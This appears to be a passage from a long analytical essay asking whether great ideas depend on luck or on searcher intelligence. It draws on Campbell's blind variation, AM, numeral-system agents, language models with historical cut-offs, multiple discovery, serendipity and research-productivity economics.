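This seems to support Kruel, but only because the definition gives no credit for creativity to a person who knows an idea's usefulness in advance. Creative ideas are therefore bound to be at least partly blind. Cziko discusses the charge that such theories are tautologies, and Simonton admits that his version may look like one. He answers that it makes testable predictions, but there is evidence against one of the best known, that prolific creators have the same proportion of successes as others. Simonton now says that he derived this prediction by applying to finished works what Campbell had said about single thoughts. The psychologist Robert Sternberg called the theory a "conventional religious faith", and other critics argue that expertise guides creative people too well for their ideas to count as blind.

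Even if Campbell was right, we can infer little from his theory about how long a discovery takes. Simonton gives the example of James Watson, who tried to fit the four bases of DNA together inside the double helix. Watson had four combinations to consider and knew that one must work. Each was therefore a partly blind guess, with *v* at about 0.25, but he needed at most four tries. Both versions of the 40-digit guessing game are also blind in Campbell's sense, since the searcher never knows in advance whether a change will be right, but the version without a count takes billions of times as many tries as the version with one.

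Simonton contrasts Watson with a palaeontologist who digs at a site without knowing whether it contains fossils. Archimedes would have been closer to the palaeontologist, since he had no assurance that a better notation existed. Campbell's theory also leaves Meno's question partly open. Something has to select among the candidates, and if the standards of selection came from earlier trial and error, they reflect what was useful in the past.

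### Changing the rules

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), distinguished between exploring a conceptual space and transforming it. A conceptual space contains all the ideas that a particular set of rules permits. Exploring it means looking for new ideas within those rules, while transforming it means changing a rule so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Mathematicians transformed a space when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and got new geometries. A scribe who uses additive signs explores the space by thinking of a neater order for them, and transforms it by letting a sign's position determine its value.

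A search that stays within the rules can never find place value, but a searcher can vary the rules. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins showed in 2006 that transforming a space can be described as exploring a larger space of rule sets. Search can therefore reach new concepts in principle, but the larger space is vast, and most changes to a set of rules produce nonsense. Boden thought that judging the results was one of the two main obstacles for programs that transform spaces.

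The program AM, or Automated Mathematician, which Douglas Lenat completed at Stanford in 1976, had no stated problem to solve. Lenat gave it about 115 basic concepts, such as sets and lists but not numbers, and about 250 heuristics for creating further concepts and scoring how interesting they were. A concept scored higher, for example, if AM arrived at it by more than one route. AM reached numbers, then addition and multiplication. It reversed multiplication to get the divisors of a number, and a heuristic about extreme cases led it to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. It then conjectured that every number has a unique set of prime factors, and it also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture.

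General standards of interest can therefore partly replace a stated goal. But AM eventually ran out of interesting concepts, and Ritchie and Hanna found in 1984 that the program did not fully match Lenat's description of it. In the same year, Lenat and Brown explained that much of AM's success came from LISP, the language Lenat wrote it in. In LISP, a short program can check whether two lists are identical by comparing their first items and then doing the same with the rest. Deleting the comparison of items leaves a program that checks only whether the lists are equally long, which is close to the idea of number. LISP has its roots in mathematics, so small changes to short LISP programs often produced meaningful mathematics. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was also supposed to improve its own heuristics, but small changes to those mostly produced nonsense until he devised a more suitable language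 for them.

The explanation makes AM less impressive, but it also weakens Kruel's claim that great ideas are scattered at random. How far a search must go to reach an idea depends partly on how the searcher represents the problem. The likeness between 2 and 20 is visible on a counting board but not in Greek letter numerals. Someone making small changes to a drawing of the board would therefore reach place value much sooner than someone making small changes to the letters.

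Asvin G. (2025), in *The Second Machine Turn*, suggests a more general way to recognise a good concept, by how much searching it saves. A proof of 20 lines with 100 options for each line has 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, possible versions. That is far too many to try, although the essay is wrong to say it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰. Mathematicians can still find proofs because a good concept replaces many small steps with one large one. To find the area under a curve, for example, they can often subtract one number from another instead of adding up infinitely many thin strips.

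By this standard, place value is a good concept, since written multiplication takes far fewer steps with it than with Roman numerals. But a searcher sees the saving only after working out the methods that go with the notation. Matuschak thinks the inventor would have needed to alternate between using the notation to gain mathematical insights and using those insights to improve the notation. Asvin G. argues that people can rely on a pattern for generations before anyone defines it clearly enough to use elsewhere. Greek astronomers, for example, wrote only their fractions by position.

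### Judging the new by the old

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gave a reason why even a careful test might reject a great idea. He argued that scientists normally work within a framework, or paradigm, that determines which problems matter and what counts as a solution. A new framework changes some of these standards, so scientists can't fully judge it by the old ones. Copernicus's astronomy was at first no more accurate than Ptolemy's. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a supposed substance that burning things release, could explain why metals resemble one another, but lost this explanation when they accepted Lavoisier's theory.

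Kuhn later stressed that scientists on both sides of a revolution value accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but weigh them differently. So a searcher can still get some information from the old standards, although they may mislead her. A Roman clerk who valued agreement with the counting board would have scored place value below his own numerals. But this problem is milder for notations than for theories, because clerks using either notation agree that 27 times 15 is 405. They can also time both methods, even if they disagree about whether speed matters more than protection against fraud.

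Kuhn also observed that before a revolution, scientists usually notice anomalies, results that the old framework can't explain. An anomaly shows that something is wrong, but not what should replace it. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises an argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind that Einstein had hardly even this much help with general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity fitted the data extremely well. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had explained by an unseen planet called Vulcan. Zahavy thinks that an AI trained to reduce errors would also have added a planet. In his view, a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but not invent those assumptions. Einstein arrived at them by imagining what a falling person would feel, and Zahavy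 doubts that a system trained on language can do that.

This underestimates the clues physicists had. Einstein's 1905 theory conflicted with Newton's theory of gravity, because it ruled out influences faster than light and Newton's gravity acted instantly. Physicists had also measured very precisely that all bodies fall at the same rate, but couldn't say why. Mercury's orbit was a poor guide to the new concept, but it was a very good test of it, and Einstein used it to recognise the right theory. Newton's theory left a drift of 43 arcseconds per century in the orbit unexplained. A version of general relativity that Einstein tried in 1913 gave 18, and the final version, in November 1915, gave 43.

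### Agents that invent numerals

In *Learning Approximate and Exact Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Johansson (2021) had two software agents search for numeral systems by playing a game. One agent received a number and sent a signal, and the other guessed the number. The researchers rewarded both for good guesses. The agents started with no shared signals and developed simple numeral systems similar to human ones, either approximate or exact up to a limit.

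Each message in that game was a single signal, so the agents couldn't build 27 out of 20 and 7. In *Learning Efficient Recursive Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, Silvi, Thomas and colleagues (2024) gave agents a grammar that combines digits and multipliers by multiplying, adding and subtracting. With the digits 1 to 9 and the multiplier 10, the number 27 is 2 × 10 + 7. The program could change the numeral system in six ways, such as removing the largest digit or turning it into a multiplier. In each round the agents tried the current system and a changed one, then kept whichever led to better guesses.

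Silvi and colleagues started from eight inefficient systems covering the numbers from 1 to 50. One had words for 1, 4, 7, 8 and 15 and the multipliers 10 and 33. They ran each system twice, for 100 rounds. The agents generally came close to the best possible compromise between few words to learn and short expressions, although some of the worst starting systems might have needed more rounds. One of the best systems under this grammar has words for 1 to 11 and a single multiplier, 12. So agents that don't know what an efficient numeral system looks like can get close to one if they learn how well each attempt works.

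Nothing like place value emerged, nor could it have, because the six changes affect only the lists of digits and multipliers, not the grammar. In Boden's terms, the agents could explore the space but not transform it. In this grammar, a system with ten as its only multiplier expresses 227 as (2 × 10 + 2) × 10 + 7. Since the multiplier is always ten, a reader could work out where it belongs, so someone could drop it and the plus signs to get 2 2 7. If the agents had been able to drop the multiplier, 20 would have looked like 2, and the listener would have made worse guesses until the agents also introduced a zero.

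A researcher could extend the experiment by letting the agents leave out a multiplier and add a sign for an empty place. The result would face the same objection as BACON, though, because the researcher would have supplied most of the idea. The agents also communicated but never calculated, so they had no use for the main benefit of place value. *Evaluating the relationship between regularity and learnability in recursive numeral systems* (2026) makes a comparison closer to the one the Greek clerk needed. It scores numeral systems by how quickly an agent learns to read them.

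### Language models that stop at a date

These agents began with almost no knowledge, whereas Kruel imagined a Babylonian who had learned everything known in his time. A language model trained only on text from before a certain date is closer to that Babylonian. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has asked whether a model with a cut-off of 1911 could discover general relativity.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. They suggest testing such models on later inventions, including Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but they don't report having tried. They did test whether models trained on the old text could write programs in Python, a language created some 60 years after the cut-off, when shown a few examples. The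 successes were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, talkie produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This took some grasp of how to undo an operation, so it was more than copying, but it was far simpler than forming a new concept.

The greatest difficulty is keeping later knowledge out. An earlier version of talkie could name Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his New Deal, and the current one still has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues say this may come from misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. They also avoided the most accurate software for reading scanned pages, because it sometimes inserts modern facts. Training on text from conventional software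 gives a model only 30% of the benefit of the same amount of training on text transcribed by people, or 70% after some automatic cleaning.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured such leaks in several models, including their own TypewriterLM, by asking each model about 1,744 historical events. The table uses their more lenient scoring, in which an answer must include correct information that wasn't in the question but doesn't have to give the right year.

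| Model | Cut-off | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM's perfect score in the last column mostly reflects its limited knowledge. The other leaks are small, but a single article can invalidate a test of discovery. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to the way libraries date journals. A catalogue may give only the year a journal began, so later volumes can appear older than they are. This is a serious problem for a test on relativity, because Willem de Sitter introduced Einstein's theory to English readers in 1916 and 1917 in the *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*, a journal that began in 1827.

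The models are also still too weak for a failure to be good evidence that search can't reach a new concept. On the harder half of a set of multiple-choice questions in school science, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%, compared with about 25% for guessing. A model that struggles with school science would fail to find general relativity whether or not earlier work contained clues to it.

A stronger, modern model brings back the problem of later knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling such a model to act as if it had an earlier cut-off does not reliably remove what it knows. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms and ask models to solve them. This makes recall harder, but a model may still recognise the puzzle. Whoever wrote the puzzle has also already decided what the problem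 is, which may have been most of the work in a conceptual revolution.

### What a test for place value would need

Restricting a model's training texts by date alone would not give a usable test for place value. Positional notation is some 4,000 years old, and a model trained on early Chinese texts would learn about counting rods. Greek writing from before the death of Archimedes would be suitable, since Greek astronomers had not yet borrowed base-60 fractions. But only a few million words of it survive, whereas Luo and colleagues used 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for TypewriterLM. Modern editions of the Greek texts also use Hindu-Arabic numerals for page and line numbers.

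Dating old texts is difficult too. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cut-off of 1840. The researchers measured how poorly the model predicted accounts of successive years, and found that the error rose gradually, as "a ramp, not a step", starting before 1840. One reason is that court officials did not compile the chronicles of the reign that began in 1820 until 1856, so the training text contains less about those years. The date of a text, of the events it describes and of its surviving copy can all differ. For Greek mathematics, the surviving copies were often made more than a thousand years after the original works.

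A more practical approach would be to remove place value from a large modern collection of text. Researchers would rewrite every number in an additive notation and delete discussions of zero, decimals and computer arithmetic. They would also have to catch phrases such as "double digits" and "a six-figure salary". To check for leaks, they could teach a model trained on this text separate signs for 1 to 9, then ask what two 2s in a row mean. Someone who knows only additive notation should say four. A model that immediately said twenty-two would probably have picked up place value from the text. The researchers would also need to confirm that the model is capable enough, for example by asking it to work out the rules for adding Roman numerals.

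How they worded the task would matter at least as much as the text:

| Instruction | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| Find a quicker way to keep the tax office's accounts | The goal |
| Find a way of writing numbers that makes multiplication quicker | The goal and the thing to change |
| Find a notation with ten signs and the same rules in every column | Most of the answer |

If capable models succeeded only with the last instruction, that would support Kruel's view. Success with the middle one would suggest that a search can find place value once someone has asked the right question. Success with the first would be strong evidence that finding the idea takes neither luck nor a hint. Researchers could also measure how much mentions of counting boards help by comparing models whose training text included them with models whose text did not.

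The researchers should keep every notation a model proposes, not only its final choice. They could then have other agents learn each notation and time those agents on the same sums. If a model proposed place value and discarded it, it would have solved the search problem but not the recognition problem. The researchers could also run the test many times with models of different ability and count how many attempts each model needs. The most capable model should need about as many as the weakest if the strong reading of Kruel's argument is right.

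## What do repeated and late discoveries show about luck?

We can't rerun history to see whether Archimedes would think of place value on a second attempt. The closest substitute is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery. If great ideas depend on one person's luck, multiple discovery should be rare.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of discoveries and inventions made independently by more than one person. The list had 148 entries, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*. Two standard examples are calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both developed, and natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace both proposed. Both were conceptual revolutions, so at least some conceptual revolutions have had more than one discoverer.

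### Merton's argument

The sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, thought multiple discoveries suggest that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He added that this idea was itself a multiple discovery, since many people, including Macaulay, Engels and Einstein, had come upon it, but that nobody had taken it much further.

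Greek mathematicians had the tools for place value, but historians know of none who was looking for a better way to write whole numbers. Merton's argument requires such attention to the problem, so it gives no reason to expect that they would have found one.

Merton also held that multiple discovery is the normal pattern. As the historian Brooke summarises his view, a discovery with only one known finder would have been made by others if the first had not published it, and scientists' concern for priority suggests that they expect rivals to be close behind. The claim about single discoveries is hard to refute, because publishing a discovery stops other people from searching for it. The work of the 18th-century physicist Henry Cavendish allows a fairer test, because he left much of it unpublished. *Classics in Historiography of Science* notes that other scientists later made many of the same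 discoveries without knowing of his. But these included the law of force between electric charges, which physicists were already trying to find.

### How common is it?

The economist Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of examples can't show how often multiple discovery happens. He reviews several attempts to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If those projects were on average half finished, the risk per project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists record their protein models in a database before publication, and 2.9% of the proteins there had more than one team working on them independently. The rate was far lower for US patents, with only about 0.02% of applications leading to a formal dispute over who had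 invented something first.

The rate is much higher for famous inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) examined about 190 inventions from Wikipedia's timeline for 1800 to 1970. He found that more than one person or team had worked on the same idea in 105 cases, and that more than one had succeeded or come close in 72. This is strong evidence that inventions are often repeated, but it falls short of Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time.

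Importance explains much of the difference between Clancy's rates and Potter's, because more people work on problems they can see are important. In the protein data, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others.

Clancy infers that the fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people look for them, so if one person gives up, decades may pass before another tries. Potter is less worried because his list includes inventions that people valued only later, and its overall rate is still high. He admits that this is weak evidence, since he did not count those inventions separately from the rest. Place value was surely a fragile idea before its invention.

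### What counts as the same discovery?

These figures also depend on what counts as a repetition. According to INSEAD Knowledge, social scientists have debated this for decades, sometimes fiercely, because two people can reach the same idea by different routes and describe it in different words. Potter counts an earlier description if it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Describing inventions more broadly also produces more repetitions. For example, Charles Parsons and Gustaf de Laval appear together as inventors of the steam turbine, although their turbines were of different types.

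Mathematics largely avoids this problem, since anyone can check whether two people proved the same theorem. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, found many examples, including Cook's theorem, which made P versus NP a central question in computer science. Stephen Cook proved it in North America in 1971, and Leonid Levin found essentially the same result in the Soviet Union at about the same time. The theorem introduced the concept behind the term "NP-hard", so it is a better example for Kruel's critics than a race to build a telephone.

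Independence is harder to establish. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but Hancock apparently started after he got a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Potter tried to exclude such cases, though he often had to trust the existing histories. Even people who have never heard of each other may have read the same books. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) describes the concept as placing scientists in a community, where continual exchange fosters discoveries. Darwin and Wallace, for example, had both read Malthus on population. Their agreement shows that people with that background could arrive at the idea, but not how long someone without it would have taken.

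### Blindfolded people in an orchard

A high rate of repeated discovery doesn't rule out luck, because a model based entirely on chance also produces many repetitions. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. On average one person reaches for each apple, but several people reach for some apples and nobody reaches for others.

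The Poisson distribution gives the proportions. If the average number of finders per idea is λ, the chance that exactly *k* people find a particular idea is e^(−λ) × λᵏ / *k*!, where e is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. Price compared the results for λ = 1 with a collection of more than 260 multiples that Merton had examined:

| Number of finders | Model, per 1,000 ideas | Merton's cases |
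|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | Fewer than 1 | At least 8 |

Simonton took this further in two studies in the 1970s. In *Abstracts 1-199*, he reports that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that a large proportion of possible discoveries must never be made, and that luck is too important for either genius or social conditions to be the main explanation. A larger analysis of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors supported chance most strongly as an explanation, followed by the intellectual climate of the time. The technology writer Kelly (2010) cites Simonton's work as evidence that inventors are almost interchangeable.

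The good fit is weaker evidence for luck than it seems, because a Poisson distribution appears whenever many people each have a small, independent chance of success, whatever determines that chance. A thousand mathematicians who follow a good clue can produce the same pattern as a thousand people who guess, but with a higher average.

The fit also gets worse for ideas with many finders. In Merton's list, the ratio of ideas with two finders to those with three implies an average of about 0.85 finders per idea, but the ratio of those with four to those with five implies almost 1.8. We would expect this if some ideas are much easier to find than others, but it could also mean that historians overlook cases with only two finders, as Simonton suspected. In a later book, he still treats chance as the primary cause but says that logic, genius and the intellectual climate can help or hinder it.

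### What happens when people search harder?

The average number of finders per idea matters far more than whether the process is random. The next table shows how often a field misses an idea, how many of the ideas it finds have more than one finder, and what happens if it makes five times as many attempts.

| Average finders | Ideas missed | Multiples among found ideas | Ideas missed with five times the effort |
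|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 42% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 10% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 2.5% | 78% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.5% | 95% |

Suppose 1,000 researchers are working in a field, and an idea has five finders on average. Each researcher has only a 1 in 200 chance of finding it, so anyone who succeeds has been lucky. Yet the field has less than a 1% chance of missing it. A biographer of the discoverer could truthfully describe a series of fortunate accidents, even though someone was almost certain to find the idea. If an idea has only 0.05 finders on average, the field needs luck too, and would usually miss the idea even with five times the effort.

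Clancy's 2 to 3% for ordinary papers is close to the row for 0.05. Potter's 72 repeated successes out of 190 would fit an average of about 0.9, close to the top row. But these averages cover only the short time before news of a discovery spreads and other people stop looking. A field that misses an idea this year can find it later. Clancy calculates that if there is a 2 to 3% chance each year that somebody else publishes an idea, the chance that nobody else has published it after 20 years is 54 to 67%. At 10% a year, which he thinks plausible for important ideas, this falls to 12%.

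Average waiting times support a different conclusion from the table. If an idea has 0.05 finders per decade on average, the average wait is 200 years, and five times the effort cuts it to 40. In this model, the wait is inversely proportional to the effort, however rare the idea. A millionfold increase in effort would reduce 200 years to less than two hours. So Kruel can't conclude from chance alone that a much more powerful searcher would gain only a little.

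He could reply that a million times the effort seldom produces a million times as many independent attempts. The people in the orchard reach in different directions, whereas an accelerated Babylonian might keep reaching in the same one because of his old habits and assumptions. Copies of one mind could have the same problem. Variety among searchers matters as well as speed. Place-value notation was invented independently four or five times in about 3,500 years, or roughly once every 800 years, by people from very different societies.

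### Accidents

Serendipity, or finding something valuable without looking for it, seems to be the clearest case of luck. Horace Walpole coined the word in 1754 for discoveries made by accident and sagacity. Merton and Elinor Barber traced its history in *The Travels and Adventures of Serendipity*, finished in 1958 but not published in English until 2004. They showed that later writers often left out the sagacity.

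In 2018 Ohid Yaqub, who studies science policy, used Merton's archives to distinguish four types of serendipity:

| Type | What the searcher was doing | What he or she found | An example that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Working on a particular problem | A solution to a different one | William Perkin tried to make quinine and got a purple dye |
| Mertonian | Working on a particular problem | A solution by an unexpected route | Goodyear, by his own account, let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
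| Bushian | Exploring without a target | A solution to an existing problem | Röntgen's X-rays soon helped surgeons find bullets |
| Stephanian | Exploring without a target | A solution to a problem that arose later | Kepler used Apollonius's geometry to describe orbits |

Kruel's argument applies to only some of these cases. Goodyear knew what he wanted and could recognise it, so the accident just shortened an ordinary search. Apollonius's work on conic sections fits Kruel's view better, since nobody could have known that an astronomer would need ellipses about 1,800 years later. But as with Mandelbrot's fractals, the unpredictable use does not show that the geometry was hard to discover.

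Estimates of how often luck of this kind occurs vary with the definition. In 1996 Juan Miguel Campanario examined 205 commentaries by scientists on their own highly cited papers and found that about 8% mentioned serendipity. Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson reported in 2012 that serendipity contributed to about a quarter of the drugs in clinical use and about a third of cancer drugs. They also included drugs that chemists had derived from an earlier lucky find, which raises the figures. Scientists may also leave accidents out of their accounts, or exaggerate them because they make good stories.

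Better searching might still help when a discovery is unexpected, because somebody has to notice the result and see what it is good for. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, distinguishes lucky guesses, which occur to a person at once and happen to be right, from ideas that score highly on his formula for creativity. In both cases the person doesn't know beforehand whether the idea will work, but somebody still has to test the creative idea afterwards. A searcher who tests more ideas, or predicts results more precisely, will notice more surprises.

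The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* makes a stronger case for luck. It argues that unknown scientists, rather than famous ones, tend to open up new frontiers because prior knowledge traps famous scientists in established habits. The article presents this as a clue rather than proof, but it is weak evidence unless success rates are also compared. Unknown scientists far outnumber famous ones, so we would expect them to make many discoveries anyway.

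Lemley adds that true singletons often come from an accident or an error in an experiment, which makes sense, since few people will make the same mistake. But some accidents are common. Potter mentions that seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel independently. Rust was such an expensive problem that anyone who happened to make a steel that resisted it had a reason to pay attention. Each of the seven could have been lucky even though the discovery was almost bound to happen.

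### Inventions that seem late

When an invention seems to have come late only because of luck, something it needed was often missing earlier. This may have been a material, a demand for the result, or the idea itself.

The transistor is a clear case of an invention delayed by missing materials. When Bell Labs tried to patent it in 1948, it found that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar device in 1926. Potter thinks that almost certainly nobody could have built a working version with the materials of the time. Lilienfeld gained nothing from having the idea 20 years early. More effort would have helped only if it had gone into making purer materials.

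At first there was little demand for the electric telegraph. Francisco Salvá proposed one based on Volta's battery in 1804, and Francis Ronalds built a working telegraph in his garden in 1816. He offered it to the British Admiralty, which had just finished a long war and replied that telegraphs of any kind were now "wholly unnecessary". Samuel Morse began work in 1832, apparently without knowing of these earlier attempts, and by then railways were about to give people a strong reason to send messages faster than a train.

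The bicycle is harder to classify. In 1817 Karl von Drais built a wooden machine with two wheels in line, which the rider pushed along with his feet. Cartwrights had been able to make such wheels for centuries. Pedals became popular only in the 1860s, and the modern shape, with a chain driving the back wheel, arrived in the 1880s. Better bearings, wire spokes and rubber tyres explain much of the later progress, while poor roads and the availability of horses explain some of the earlier lack of interest.

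None of these explains why nobody is known to have built even the wooden version earlier. In a 2019 essay, Jason Crawford notes that earlier inventors had tried to make human-powered carriages, which had four wheels and were too heavy. To get to the bicycle, they had to think of a mechanical horse instead of a mechanical carriage. Someone who tried an early version for a minute would also have fallen off, because balancing on two wheels takes practice. Like the Greek clerk with his half-way numerals, an inventor could have been close to a great improvement and still had a discouraging result.

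Randomised trials needed hardly any equipment. To compare two treatments fairly, a doctor assigns patients by lot, so that he cannot give the healthier ones his favourite treatment. The physician Jan Baptist van Helmont proposed this in a book published in 1648. He challenged doctors who believed in bloodletting to divide several hundred patients with him by lot and compare the number of funerals, but as far as historians know, nobody accepted.

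Three centuries later, in 1948, Britain's Medical Research Council published its trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis. Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients who received the drug had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who did not. In the 1920s, the statistician Ronald Fisher had used farming experiments to explain how random assignment lets a researcher calculate whether chance could have produced a difference. Van Helmont had a fair way to divide patients, but he had no such theory, and few of his colleagues doubted their own judgement enough to want a test.

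So the core of the idea arrived in 1648, but its justification came late. The same is true of several inventions whose delays look like failures of imagination. Somebody had part of the idea, but it was of little use until another part arrived. This makes the long delays weaker evidence that ideas are randomly scattered, and better evidence for gaps that a searcher crosses by changing several things together.

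### Hindsight and missing ideas

Calling an invention late also requires a judgement about when people could have found it, and hindsight distorts that judgement. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups that different outcomes had occurred. People tended to judge the outcome they had heard about as more predictable, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

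When the biologist Thomas Huxley read Darwin's theory of natural selection, he called himself extremely stupid for not having thought of it. The ancient Greeks knew that offspring resemble their parents and that some animals survive when others die. Aristotle even considered, and rejected, the idea that useful body parts arise by coincidence and last because their owners survive. The difficult step was to realise that natural selection could account for most of the diversity of life. Darwin and Wallace could draw on fossils, evidence that the Earth was old and detailed comparisons between species, none of which Aristotle had.

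Hindsight affects both sides of the dispute. It makes the clues to an idea seem obvious, which favours Kruel's critics. But it also makes it seem mysterious that earlier people missed the idea, which favours Kruel, because luck seems the only explanation left. If place value was less obvious then than it looks now, we need less luck to explain why Archimedes did without it.

The other bias comes from the ideas that nobody recorded. Suppose a field has 100 easy ideas, with an average of one finder each, and 1,000 difficult ones, with an average of 0.05. Under the chance model, people will find about 63 of the easy ideas and 49 of the difficult ones. They will miss nearly 1,000, almost all of them difficult. A historian who studies the 112 successes will see about 28 multiples, only one of them from the difficult group. Because the missed ideas left no record, the historian could easily conclude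 that ideas tend to appear once conditions are right.

The record also omits repetitions. Researchers often drop an idea when they learn that somebody else has published it, and others search the literature before they start. Potter found it hard to say anything about minor inventions, because few people write histories of them. Omitting repetitions makes discovery look more dependent on individuals than it is, although the missing ideas make it look more inevitable.

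Periods when scientific communities lost contact give some evidence of what each one missed. During the First World War, scientists on opposite sides cited each other's recent work far less, and Clancy describes a study of paper titles which found that their subjects drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem that nobody he asked in the United States could help with, although Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet researchers on each side of the same division arrived at a version of Cook's theorem.

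Clancy suggests checking how much of the most cited Soviet mathematics had a counterpart in the West. The overlap could also give a rough estimate of how many ideas both sides missed, by a method similar to one ecologists use to count fish. If each side found 100 ideas and 20 were the same, the West found a fifth of the Soviet ideas. If the West also found a fifth of all possible ideas, there were about 500, of which the two sides together found 180 and missed 320. The true number missed would probably be higher, because both sides tend to find the easy ideas and both started from the same mathematics.

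## How much does more intelligence speed up discovery?

Economists who study discovery usually count researchers, because their number is easier to measure than their quality. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) calculate research productivity by dividing the rate of progress by the number of effective researchers, which they estimate from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. Their best-known example is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The pace hardly changed between the early 1970s and 2014, but by 2014 the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers to maintain it.

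The chip industry got through about 21 doublings in that time, and each took only about 15% more research than the one before. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that each doubling of productivity takes more than eight times as much research as the last. Chips were therefore an unusually good field to search, and research productivity fell quickly there because so many people were searching.

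In the searchlight formula, *b* is the factor by which the distance to the next discovery grows. It is about 1.15 for each doubling of chip density, so a searcher who became more than 15% more powerful with each doubling would have sped up without hiring anybody. Human engineers gained less than that, even with the latest computers. An AI might gain more, because faster chips let it think faster or run more copies of itself. But Bloom and colleagues did not compare better researchers with worse ones, so we cannot infer from their figures how many ordinary engineers one much more intelligent engineer would replace. Chip designers also knew exactly what they were trying to improve, while the users of Greek numerals did not.

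In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that progress takes more people partly because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. He found that US inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, their teams grew by about 17% per decade, and they became less likely to change fields. In a later paper, he found that the age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did their most important work rose by about six years over the 20th century.

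Much of this burden comes from the way people learn. A child has to start from nothing, whereas a company can copy a trained AI in minutes. The burden also depends on which ideas a field already has. A pupil using place value has to memorise at most 45 sums, compared with 135 for Greek letter numerals, so a conceptual revolution can make a subject quicker to learn.

### Ability within the human range

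To test whether more able people discover more, long-term studies have measured people's ability when they were young and counted what they produced decades later. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) followed 1,586 unusually able Americans who had taken the mathematics part of the SAT, a college entrance test, by age 13. Even among those who earned the same level of degree, people with higher scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication more than 25 years after the test.

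*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) compared contestants' scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils marked out of 42, with their later careers. Each extra point was associated with about 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.5% more citations. If that effect compounds, ten extra points correspond to about 55% more citations. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with a doctorate from a top-ten department.

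Some of this may reflect motivation, or the better teachers and jobs that a gold medallist can get. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) helps a little here, by linking the tests that Finnish men take as conscripts to patent records. It found that IQ had an effect apart from its influence on education, and that it mattered more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or lawyer.

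These studies are good evidence against the strong version of Kruel's argument, that intelligence hardly helps with real novelty, although most patents and papers answer questions that somebody had already asked. The studies can't show what happens above the human range, where citations might keep rising with test scores at the same rate, level off or rise faster.

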